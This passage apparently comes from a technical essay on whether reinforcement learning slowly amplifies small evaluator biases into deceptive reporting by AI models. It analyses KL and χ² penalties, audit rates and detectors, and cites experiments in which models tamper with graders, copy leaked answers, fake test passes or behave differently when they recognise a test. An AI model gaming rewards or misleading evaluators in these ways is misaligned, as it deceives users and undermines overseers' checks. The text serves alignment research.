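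A KL penalty constrains a specific behavior only loosely, because a small change in the output distribution can change that behavior a lot. *FIPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning leaves the output distribution identical at over 98% of generation steps, and that measures such as KL divergence fail to locate the few steps that change. A false report may differ from an honest one by only a few words. If the coding assistant's rate of false reports after failures rose from 0.1% to 20%, the divergence on those tasks would increase by about 0.88. If those tasks made up a tenth of all prompts, the average divergence would rise by only 0.09, which a developer watching that average could easily overlook.

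### Rare responses with extreme rewards

A KL penalty can also fail because a few responses earn enormous rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) divides the reward into true usefulness and error, and studies rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses earns at least 1,000 points, purely because of an error. A policy that gives such a response once in a thousand attempts gains at least one point on average, while its divergence is only about 0.006. If one response in a trillion earns at least a million points, a policy can make the same gain by giving it once in a million attempts, and the divergence falls to about 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy tail, a policy exists for any average reward,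 however high, and any positive divergence, however small, though it may be no more useful than the reference model.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A policy learning from its own samples would rarely produce a response with a probability of one in a million. The problem also can't arise when rewards have an upper bound, as they do for the coding assistant. Its false reports can still become more frequent, simply because β is small.

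Kwa and colleagues are more optimistic about light-tailed errors. They prove that if the error is also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimal policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty approaches zero. They tested two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for the text that one of the models would rate highest. Using the best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But they doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice. An evaluator that systematically prefers false reports violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the coding assistant.

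### Penalties that restrict rare behavior more

A penalty can also use measures of distance other than KL divergence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that developers choose a reward because it tracks their real goal under some familiar policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a reward and getting worse results, by the true goal, than the familiar policy did. They prove that a suitable penalty on distance from the familiar policy guarantees a lower bound on improvement in the true goal. A stronger correlation between the chosen reward and the true goal under the familiar policy allows a weaker penalty.

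Their preferred penalty compares the situations that the two policies reach as well as the actions they take, since one unusual action can lead an agent into completely different situations. It also replaces the usual KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities and so penalizes making a rare behavior common much more heavily. In experiments that included traffic control, blood glucose regulation and language-model training, this kind of penalty led to better results on the true goal than the usual one.

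The difference is easy to see in the two-response model. If the penalty is λ times the χ² divergence, the rate of false reports rises by

p − p₀ = Δp₀(1 − p₀)/(2λ).

The rate of false reports now grows in proportion to Δ/λ instead of exponentially. With λ at 0.001, it levels off at about 1.1%, whereas a KL penalty with β at 0.001 would let false reports become dominant. λ and β aren't on the same scale, but the KL limit is far more sensitive to a weight that is slightly too small.

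The χ² penalty also restricts good behaviour that starts out rare. Suppose the model solves a task in 1% of attempts, and a solution earns 0.70 more reward than an honest failure. With a weight of 0.1, the KL penalty would let the success rate reach 92%, while the χ² penalty would stop it at about 4.5%. A developer who wants the model to learn new skills would have to choose a lower weight, which would also let false reports become more common.

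No choice of distance fully avoids this conflict. Moya and colleagues prove that a penalty based only on the policy and the evaluator's verdicts can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. If the evaluator accepts both a correct response and a wrong one, its verdicts don't distinguish them, so an update against one of them could suppress either the error or the correct response.

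### Staying close without a penalty

Removing the penalty may matter less than the formulas suggest, because training on a model's own samples already tends to keep it near its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept more of their earlier abilities than the fine-tuned ones, and the language models had moved a smaller KL distance from their starting point.

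To find the cause, the researchers tested four training methods on the science questions. The two that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. This fits the idea that on-policy training mostly reweights what the model already does.

Shenfeld and colleagues support the idea with a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the full-reward policy closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. When the model can represent it, this is the starting policy restricted to the responses the evaluator accepts. Misleading responses would then keep their original share of accepted responses, so a rare trick would stay rare as long as honest responses could also earn full reward.

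The theorem gives much less protection when honest responses earn less reward than misleading ones. If only misleading responses earn full reward on a task, every policy that earns full reward misleads the evaluator, including the closest one. The coding assistant faces this whenever it can't solve a task and honest accounts of failure earn only partial credit.

Real training may not behave as the theorem predicts, even when correct and misleading responses earn the same reward. The proof treats training as a series of idealized projections, but the plain gradient can change the balance between equally rewarded responses. The copied-hints experiment by Moya and colleagues also used no penalty. In that experiment, a policy that passed every test while keeping the original mix of accepted answers would have been correct about 44% of the time. The trained model was correct only 2.2% of the time,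 so on-policy training moved it much further toward the exploit than earning the reward required.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models. Their experiments also measured how well models kept old abilities, not whether they stayed honest. A model can keep nearly all of its general knowledge while changing the few words it uses to tell a user whether its code works.

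## When honesty rewards, audits and growing skill reverse the push

A KL penalty counteracts a behavior only after it has started to spread. A reward for honesty changes the gap Δ itself, and in both growth laws the sign of Δ determines whether the behavior becomes more or less common. If honest accounts of failure earned the coding assistant an extra 0.03, false reports would earn 0.01 less than honest ones instead of 0.02 more. In the two-response model, the average update would then make false reports rarer, however long the run lasted.

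The reversed push is slow when the behavior is already rare. Under the plain gradient with η set to 1, a gap of −0.02 reduces false reports from 20% to 10% in about 340 steps, but takes about 50,000 steps to reduce them from 0.1% to 0.05%. An opposing reward can therefore stop a rare behavior from spreading without nearly eliminating it.

### The break-even audit rate

Trainers can't reward honesty reliably unless they know which answers are honest. They can find out for some answers by auditing them, which means checking them more thoroughly than the usual evaluator does.

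Suppose the model can make an honest attempt, which earns 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. It can also give a misleading answer, which the evaluator accepts with probability a. Trainers audit a random fraction d of all answers, and a caught deception costs c, so it earns −c. The average reward for a misleading answer is then

(1 − d)a − dc,

while an honest attempt still earns s on average. The two are equal at the break-even audit rate

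d* = (a − s)/(a + c).

Training favors the misleading answer below this audit rate and the honest attempt above it. When a is 0.6 and c is 1, the rate is 6.25% if honest attempts succeed half the time, but 25% if they succeed only 20% of the time.

For the coding assistant, false reports earn 0.32 and honest accounts of failure earn 0.30, so the break-even audit rate is 0.02/1.32, or about 1.5%. Doubling that rate would turn the gain of 0.02 from false reports into an equal loss. But false reports are so rare that, with 256 attempts per step, a 3% audit rate would catch one only about every 130 steps. The average push would favor honesty, but a short run could easily end before any false report was punished.

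A heavier punishment reduces the number of audits needed. Raising c from 1 to 10 lowers the required audit rate in the example from 6.25% to about 0.9%. Standard GRPO limits this reduction because its rescaling keeps every advantage in a group of eight above about −2.5, however large the punishment.

The formula also holds only if audits always detect the deception. If an audit detects it with probability q and otherwise leaves the evaluator's verdict unchanged, the required audit rate rises to d*/q. If audits detect half of all deceptions, the two rates above double to 12.5% and 50%. If q is below d*, even auditing every answer isn't enough.

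Audits may also wrongly punish honest attempts. If this happens in a fraction f of audits of honest attempts, the break-even rate becomes

(a − s) / [q(a + c) − f(s + c)].

With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the required rates are about 15% and 59%. An average value of q can also be misleading, because penalizing the behavior a monitor detects can select for behavior it doesn't detect.

### How growing skill changes the balance

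As a model gets better at a task, s rises and the advantage of misleading the evaluator shrinks. In the example, the break-even audit rate falls from 25% to 6.25% as the success rate rises from 20% to 50%. Once honest attempts succeed more than 60% of the time, they receive more reward than misleading answers even without audits. Growing skill could also increase the advantage of misleading the evaluator if the model learned to write more convincing false answers, since that would raise a.

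Trainers rarely keep a model on tasks it has mastered, though, because a group of equally rewarded responses gives no learning signal under GRPO. New, harder tasks lower s again and restore the push toward deception. Suppose 70% of tasks are familiar and the model solves 70% of those, but only 20% of the new ones. Its average success rate is 55%, which gives a break-even audit rate of about 3%. At that rate, a misleading answer to a new task would still earn 0.35 more reward on average than an honest attempt. A model that can tell the two kinds of task apart could learn to mislead only on the hard ones, so trainers should base the audit rate on those tasks instead of the average.

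Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the effect of skill directly in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. It earns b for answering "correct", which the reward doesn't check, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model finds such an input. The honest attempt earns more on average when pr/b is above 1. A bluff is a false statement, but no person or AI judge comes to believe it, because the evaluator is an automatic rule.

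The researchers trained models with up to about four billion parameters on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured p before training and chose payoffs on both sides of the threshold. They defined collapse as an honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

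When the ratio started slightly below the threshold, honesty could still recover if the model got better at the task. In the logic puzzles, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. With a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs but returned to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. By then, the model's success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07.

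A control experiment indicates that the improvement caused the recovery. The control rewarded honest verdicts at random instead of checking the evidence, with the same average reward as at the start, so getting better at the task brought no extra reward. All four control runs collapsed.

Harder puzzles made recovery less likely. A similar model started with a success rate of 0.66 on puzzles with longer proofs. The payoffs that gave a ratio of 0.95 on the easier puzzles would give about 0.81 on these, and a run at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed. At a ratio of 0.92, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% in three runs and had recovered to only 20% to 47% after 160 steps.

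The researchers then trained the model on the harder puzzles, rewarding only answers backed by valid evidence, which raised its success rate to 0.77. When they switched to the rewards that had given a ratio of 0.92, the model ended 78% to 82% honest in all three runs. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend rewarding honest work generously until the model is good at it, then reducing the reward.

The simple threshold leaves out the effect of shared parameters. Learning to answer "correct" on correct programs also makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. The researchers estimate that, early in training on code, the ratio had to exceed about 2.1 before the average update favored honesty. At a ratio of 1.25, honest verdicts first fell almost to zero and were still recovering when the runs ended.

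Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about the same share as before training. At a ratio of 3, those shares fell to 45% and 52%. The models had become better at reporting bugs but also reported many that didn't exist. An honesty reward for one particular verdict, such as an admission of failure, could similarly teach a model to admit failures that hadn't happened.

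### Penalties for reward hacking

Khalifa and colleagues also tested ways to stop models from cheating in the arithmetic game described earlier. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that cheated most after the contaminated fine-tuning. In one set of runs, they subtracted 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model passed the test by cheating. All three penalties brought the cheating rate below 20%, and the larger ones did so faster. The model's real success rate kept improving.

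Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25, which is more than a failed honest attempt. Such penalties therefore reverse the average push only when honest attempts succeed often enough, which means more than 75% of the time with a penalty of 0.25 and more than 25% with a penalty of 0.75. This may be why the larger penalties worked faster. Detection was also perfect, because cheating required changing one of the files, which a simple comparison could reveal. The experiment therefore doesn't test occasional or unreliable audits.

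Other interventions reduced cheating but hurt real performance more. When the researchers added a strict instruction not to tamper with the test, the model's real success rate fell to zero. With a milder instruction, it settled near 40%. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model to use the exploit during training and removed that instruction afterward. Real performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

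Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. Removal requires checking every example once, before training, whereas a penalty requires running a detector throughout reinforcement learning.

Penalties also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems, where cheating meant writing code that fitted only the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, increasing the penalty reduced the share that an AI monitor classified as cheating from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. This is evidence about reward hacking, which did not necessarily involve deceiving anyone in these tasks.

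A separate open-source benchmark of training interventions tests the case where detection is imperfect. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 200 steps of 256 responses. A loophole let the model replace the function that graded its code. The starting model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses, close to the coding assistant's rate of false reports. With no intervention, use of the exploit rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it to pass without a correct solution about 79% of the time.

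Nobody had planted the exploit, and at its starting rate it appeared only about once every four steps, much less often than the exploits that took hold in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. It probably took hold anyway because the gain from cheating was far larger than the coding assistant's 0.02. A program that passed earned 3 points, while one that failed earned only half a point for correct formatting.

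With a perfect detector, penalties kept cheating near zero, and the models became better programmers than models trained without the loophole. Leaving the detected responses out of the update was slightly less effective, and cheating rose to 0.9%. The researchers suggest that the exploit persisted because related habits, such as failed attempts to replace the grader, still earned reward.

One penalized run, which used a detector that was right 90% of the time, ended with widespread cheating. Cheating responses received 0.5 points for formatting when caught and 3.5 points in total when missed. Cheating therefore averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

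The break-even formula shows why such an accurate detector wasn't enough. In units of the 3-point reward, a was 1, and c was 0 because a caught response scored no lower than an honest failure. The break-even detection rate was therefore 1 − s. The starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, so catching 80% of the cheating would have been enough on average. But on problems it solved less than 10% of the time, cheating still had a higher expected reward than honesty at 90% detection. The researchers proposed lowering the reward for a caught response by one more point, which would reduce the break-even rate on unsolvable problems from 100% to 75%.

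Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a detector worked. Penalties based on an AI judge with only about 50% accuracy still gave some protection, because the judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. But it also penalized many honest solutions, and the models learned less. Inoculation prompting was unreliable. Models rarely cheated in some runs and used the exploit almost every time in others.

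These results come from about three runs per method, and attempts to reproduce the setup have been mixed. One user reported in the public comments that the setup worked. Another trained a model with no intervention and found almost no cheating, and commenters didn't establish why. If the exploit sometimes fails to appear even without an intervention, one honest run with an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention worked.

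### Using audits to correct the update

Audits can also change the update directly, without changing the reward. Moya and colleagues propose a correction to the update that uses audits to find which accepted answers are wrong.

Let g be the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and let h be the direction that raises the probability of a hack (an accepted wrong answer) fastest. Moving directly against h can also reduce correct answers, because both kinds share parameters. The correction therefore uses only h⊥, the part of h at right angles to g, and adds −λh⊥ to each update, where λ sets its strength. When audits cover all hacks, their probability changes at the rate

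g · h − λ‖h⊥‖².

The first term is the push from the reward, and the second is the correction. Hacks become rarer when the correction is larger than the push. To first order, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. This assumes that the test accepts every correct answer.

The researchers tested the correction in the digit-replacement task with copied hints, where ordinary GRPO had left almost no correct answers. When they applied the correction and audited every accepted answer, correctness reached 97.2%. When they audited each accepted answer with a probability of one quarter, it still reached 95.2%, and hacks fell from 39.1% of answers to 4.4%. These runs averaged 72 audits, compared with about 293 for full auditing.

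A simpler version that moved directly against h did equally well in the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits. The main benefit of h⊥ was speed. After five rounds with full auditing, average correctness was 85.0% with h⊥ and 65.6% with the simpler version.

The experiment shows that audits can reverse a strong push, but in each round the correction moved the parameters at least as far as the ordinary update did. The audit labels were also always right, there was one obvious exploit, and hacks were common enough for the audits to find them easily. If only one accepted answer in a thousand had been a hack, 72 random audits would have had about a 7% chance of finding any.

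### Training models to be honest

Some experiments reward honesty toward a listener, which makes them more relevant to deception than tests of faulty graders. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a seller trying to persuade a buyer, played by another language model, to visit a house. They measured deception by comparing the buyer's beliefs about the house with the facts, before and after the conversation. Across four kinds of dialogue, this measure correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness, higher than the other measures they tried.

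The most successful run used PPO to minimize this measure. It scored 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by a standard instruction-trained version of the model. The paper describes the loss of task performance as insignificant, but average task reward was 0.40 instead of 0.53. Results varied widely between conversations, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

Two runs with another training method, KTO, better isolate the effect of the honesty objective. The run trained only on task reward had a deception score of 0.44, and the one also trained to minimize deception scored 0.29. Their task rewards were almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.41. In this setting, the added objective reduced deception without a measurable loss in persuasion. The experiment doesn't establish that people would have been misled less, because the buyer was simulated and training and evaluation used the same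 measure.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first confirms that a customer-service model knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund, and then gives it a business reason to deny the claim. Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced the model's lies to a simulated customer. Rewards that favored the business didn't increase lying by more than the noise. This is some evidence that rewarding the company's preferred outcome doesn't always produce more lies quickly, but lying could still grow slowly over a longer run.

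Honesty may also change when the reward doesn't depend on it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines whether models keep disclosing their failures when reinforcement learning rewards only task outcomes. It reports that this habit is unstable, so training the same model again may not preserve it. Even if false reports earn no extra reward, a developer therefore can't assume that the coding assistant will still admit failure after training just because it did before.

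Rewarding honesty can also produce a model whose honesty depends on expecting the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined a late training checkpoint from OpenAI's o3 model family. The researchers gave versions of it different beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the company's leadership wanted. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time, far less often than when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same sensitivity. A model that is honest only because it expects honesty to be graded could start misleading people without further training, as soon as it concludes that the audits have stopped.

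## How run length and scale change the estimate

A developer can enlarge a reinforcement learning run by taking more training steps, sampling more episodes per step, allowing longer episodes or adding more distinct tasks. All of these can use more compute, and companies often announce only the total compute. But they affect a small bias in very different ways, so ten times the compute doesn't necessarily push the model ten times as far toward false reports.

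### What scale multiplies

More steps do the most to help a small bias grow, because the average push acts again at every step.

Using more episodes per step does not change the expected gradient toward deception, because the update averages over the batch, but it does reduce the noise. A batch ten times as large cuts the random part of each step by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. A larger batch makes deception grow faster only if the developer responds to the less noisy gradient by raising the learning rate.

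A larger batch also contains more examples of rare behaviors. With 25,000 attempts at hard tasks per step, the coding assistant would make about 25 false reports per step, compared with about one every four steps with a batch of 256. But each report would count for only about a hundredth as much in the batch average, so the exposure threshold that Lyu and colleagues observed doesn't apply to batches this large.

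*BroRL* (2025) studies sampling more responses to each prompt instead of training for more steps. It proves that sampling more responses shrinks a negative term in the update that comes from unsampled responses, which makes the learning signal more reliable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, combines both approaches by following a prolonged training phase with one that samples more responses per prompt. A more reliable update follows the expected gradient more closely, whether that gradient favors better answers or false reports.

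Longer episodes use more compute without adding steps or rewards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, raised the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The compute needed for half of the eventual improvement rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, although the model ended up with a higher score. Length can also reduce a single sentence's effect on the update. If the trainer averages the loss over tokens, a false sentence in an episode ten times as long gets about a tenth of the weight. But a long task also gives the model more chances to mislead. An assistant that writes 50 progress reports, each with a 0.1% chance of a false claim, makes at least one false claim in about 4.9% of episodes.

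When the gap varies from task to task, adding more distinct tasks makes the average bias easier to distinguish from that variation. In the earlier example, it took about 225 tasks for the standard error to fall to the size of the average gap, 0.02. With an average gap of 0.002, it would take about 22,500.

Adding tasks can also reduce the share of training affected by a loophole that exists in only a few of them. *Player-1* (2026), which trains a model to play computer games, divides a fixed budget of 25,600 episodes among 2, 4, 8 or 16 environments, so each environment gets 12,800 episodes in the smallest set and 1,600 in the largest. A scoring flaw in one game would affect an eighth as many episodes in the largest set as in the smallest, while a flaw common to all the games would still affect all 25,600.

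The table shows how a tenfold increase in compute would affect the coding assistant if the learning rate stayed the same and false reports stayed close to 0.1%.

| Use of the extra compute | Average push over the run | Push relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many steps | 10 times as large | 3.2 times as large |
| Ten times as many episodes per step | Unchanged | 3.2 times as large |
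| Episodes ten times as long | Unchanged or smaller | Unchanged |

### How large recent runs are

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still one of the best-documented long runs. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each of the run's 10,400 steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes. DeepSeek trained on each response only once. The run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions.

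Khatri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps, using a recipe they call ScaleRL. They describe the batch as 2,048 prompts in one place but count batches in responses elsewhere, so the run probably totaled about 15 million episodes. They report that Nvidia's ProRL ran for about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run with very large batches of very long episodes. Each step uses 16 episodes for each of 1,568 tasks, and an episode averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, roughly ten times the limit in the ScaleRL run. A timeline of the training covers 30 steps.

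The last two columns of the table show the push divided by the noise, calculated with the crossover formula from earlier and assuming that every episode is an attempt at a hard task. For ProRL, the lower figures come from reading the batch of 64 as 64 single responses, and the higher ones come from reading it as 64 prompts with 16 responses each.

| Run | Steps | Episodes per step | Total episodes | Push/noise, gap of 0.02 | Push/noise, gap of 0.002 |
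|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| ProRL (2025) | About 2,000 | 64 or 1,024 | 0.13 or 2 million | 0.5 or 1.8 | 0.05 or 0.2 |
| ScaleRL (2025) | 7,400 | 2,048 | 15 million | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6 (2026) | At least 30 | 25,088 | At least 0.75 million | At least 1.1 | At least 0.1 |

In a run the size of R1-Zero's, the coding assistant's gap of 0.02 would produce an expected drift 2.9 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the run would almost certainly move toward false reports. With a gap of 0.002, the chance of that would be only about 61%. The result also depends on how many episodes are relevant. If hard tasks made up a tenth of the run, the ratio for the 0.02 gap would fall from 2.9 to 0.9.

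False reports can increase very little even when the gradient has a clear direction. Under the plain gradient with η set to 1, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would raise their rate from 0.1% to only the 0.126% calculated earlier, and ScaleRL's 7,400 steps would raise it to about 0.117%. A run of 30 steps would hardly change it. ScaleRL's larger batches would make the gradient easier to distinguish from noise, but R1-Zero's additional steps would raise the rate more.

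The MiMo run shows why we shouldn't take these step counts too literally. During reinforcement learning, the larger MiMo model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects. A few dozen large steps can evidently change a model a lot when the reward strongly favors the change. MiMo and R1-Zero list the same learning rate, but optimizers can turn that rate into updates of very different sizes.

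Rare behaviors may also be less likely to appear late in a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's responses fell during training in every setup they tried. It fell at almost the same rate per step with batches of 768 and 2,048, so the larger batch sampled 2.7 times as many responses before entropy reached the same level. This should improve the odds of finding a rare exploit early.

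The size of these runs is not evidence that R1-Zero or the ScaleRL model learned to mislead anyone. Both runs checked answers automatically against known solutions or tests, so a persuasive false report would have earned little extra reward. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. We can use the size of the runs to judge whether a small bias in the evaluator, if there was one, would have had time to emerge.

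### What companies disclose about compute

The leading companies have said that they are spending much more on reinforcement learning, but they have published little about how. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

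A tenfold increase could correspond to any row of the first table or a mixture of rows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that each step takes more compute as responses get longer during training, so compute can grow faster than the number of steps. Some of the money may also go into better evaluation. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo model, 12.7% of it on grading. Spending more on grading could reduce the reward for misleading behavior instead of giving that behavior more time to grow.

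An outsider estimating the push toward deception in a particular run would need the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate. They would also need how often the model misleads the evaluator and how much reward it gains by doing so. A compute total provides none of these. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained the o1 models. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists Grok 4's training methods and datasets among the details xAI had not disclosed. For these models, we can't say whether a bias of 0.02 would have been lost in noise or had time to grow.

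### Whether the bias lasts

A small bias can accumulate over a long run only if it keeps pointing in the same direction. This is less certain in long runs because developers have more time to notice an exploit and remove the reward for it.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a recipe for training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that in some coding tasks, models copied the code they were supposed to write from places such as package archives and caches. During one early run, they did this in 12.33% of the episodes in one coding environment and in 42.84% of the episodes that earned a reward, so episodes with copying were about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as the others. The developers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files from tampering, which should have eliminated most of that advantage.

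The same project's AI judge didn't penalize invalid tool use enough, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The developers introduced stricter checks, shortened the episodes and gave malformed tool calls zero reward. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. A measurement of bias at step 100 of such a run could be badly out of date by step 200.

Before training, Xiaomi had an AI agent search the coding environments for ways to cheat, fixed what it found, and repeated this until the agent could no longer find an exploit that worked. During training, a grader compared the model's attempts at each task and set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed had relied on a leaked or outside answer. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of episodes throughout the final runs.

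This is encouraging evidence about reward hacking, but 2% of a MiMo batch is about 500 episodes per step, and the count excludes hacks the grader didn't confirm. Confirmed hacks also received no less reward than honest failures. By the break-even formula from the previous section, if a model can solve a task honestly 30% of the time and an undetected hack always works, the grader must catch more than 70% of hacks for honest attempts to earn more reward on average.

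Fixing a loophole doesn't undo earlier growth in false reports. If the coding assistant's gap falls from 0.02 to zero, the push toward false reports stops, but they stay near the rate they have reached. They become less common only if the gap turns negative or other training displaces them.

Developers may also replace the evaluator. If a run uses ten evaluators in succession, and the gap averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between evaluators, there is about a 90% chance that the combined push is toward false reports, even though some evaluators favor honesty. If the evaluators' errors had no common direction, the pushes would mostly cancel. Cotra's argument is a reason to expect a common direction, since successive evaluators may miss the same things.

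Some developers deliberately keep the evaluator fixed. For MiMo's general office tasks, Xiaomi used a version of the model from before reinforcement learning as the grader, to keep the scoring stable. But a fixed grader also makes the same mistakes throughout the run, and the policy has all that time to learn which answers the grader accepts.

The tasks also change. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model has passed it in at least 90% of attempts. With a fallible checker, this rule would also drop tasks on which a trick nearly always works, which limits how much further the trick can spread on those tasks. But the model would still often fail the remaining tasks, where false reports compete with the fewest real successes. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a more active process, in which developers check training episodes for signs of reward hacking and use what they find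 to refine the rewards and create new tasks.

A model may not go through one continuous run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists for different domains with fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. Distillation replaced the previous version's stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. If ten specialists each train for 1,000 steps, a bias in one specialist has 1,000 steps to grow rather than 10,000. The student could still inherit a habit of false reporting from the coding specialist, so distillation may preserve a bias's growth without adding to it.

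Longer tasks can make the bias more persistent because they are harder to check. A test at the end of a 100,000-token coding session covers the finished program but may provide little evidence of how the model produced it or whether its progress reports were true. MiMo's training gives every token in an episode the same overall advantage, with exceptions for problems such as malformed tool calls. A well-formed false statement in an otherwise successful attempt would therefore get as much credit as the work that earned the reward. If MiMo's grader returns an unusable result, training falls back on the original reward, so a hack that passes the tests would keep its reward.

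### What large runs show about growth

Xiaomi's coding experiments come closest to showing gradual growth in a large model. The company trained the smaller MiMo model, which has 310 billion parameters, with and without a grader that compares attempts. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, policies trained without the grader increasingly adopted workarounds that made passing the tests more likely, such as relaxing validation checks, changing settings specifically for the evaluation and writing code that suppresses errors. Policies trained with the grader tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

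Suppressing errors resembles hiding the failed installation in Lang and colleagues' example. In Xiaomi's case, however, the evaluator was an automatic test, and a programmer might suppress an error without meaning to mislead anyone. The finding is also qualitative. It indicates that the workarounds became more common under pressure to pass tests, but we can't determine from it whether their growth followed the plain-gradient law, the replicator law or neither.

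Other studies compare a model before and after training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether character training, which teaches a model to follow a set of values or rules, prevents it from learning to cheat. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and two character-trained versions of it in hackable coding environments. They then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or writing special cases for the tests. Character training did not prevent reward hacking. Because the study measured cheating only before and after training, it can't show whether the cheating built up slowly or rose suddenly halfway through the run. The environments were also deliberately easy to exploit, so the study doesn't test a bias as small as the coding assistant's.

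Measurements during training are more informative because they show how a behavior grows between the start and the end. In *Player-1*, the share of turns in which the model combined several actions, such as aiming while firing, rose from 64.7% at the start to 85.4% after 50 steps and 93.2% after 100. Training did not directly reward combining actions, but doing so probably helped the model win. In log-odds, growth was fairly steady, with a rise of about 1.16 in the first 50 steps and 0.85 in the next 50. However, this behavior is harmless and was already common at the start.

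Even a detailed curve can mislead if the training setup changes during the run. R1-Zero's performance and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length. Someone who saw only the first and last checkpoints might attribute the whole difference to thousands of small updates, although part of it came from raising that limit.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, reported an increase in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a frontier model, it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Recognizing a test isn't deception, but it makes deception harder to measure because a model may behave more honestly when it recognizes a test. A flat measured rate of deception across checkpoints could therefore hide an increase outside of tests.

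Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed problems that included more deception. This is a more direct warning than the rise in evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show what caused the increase. Successive models can differ in their pre-training, fine-tuning, tasks and evaluators, as well as in how long their reinforcement learning ran. Attributing the increase to a small bias would require checkpoints from the same run and evidence that the reward favored deception throughout.

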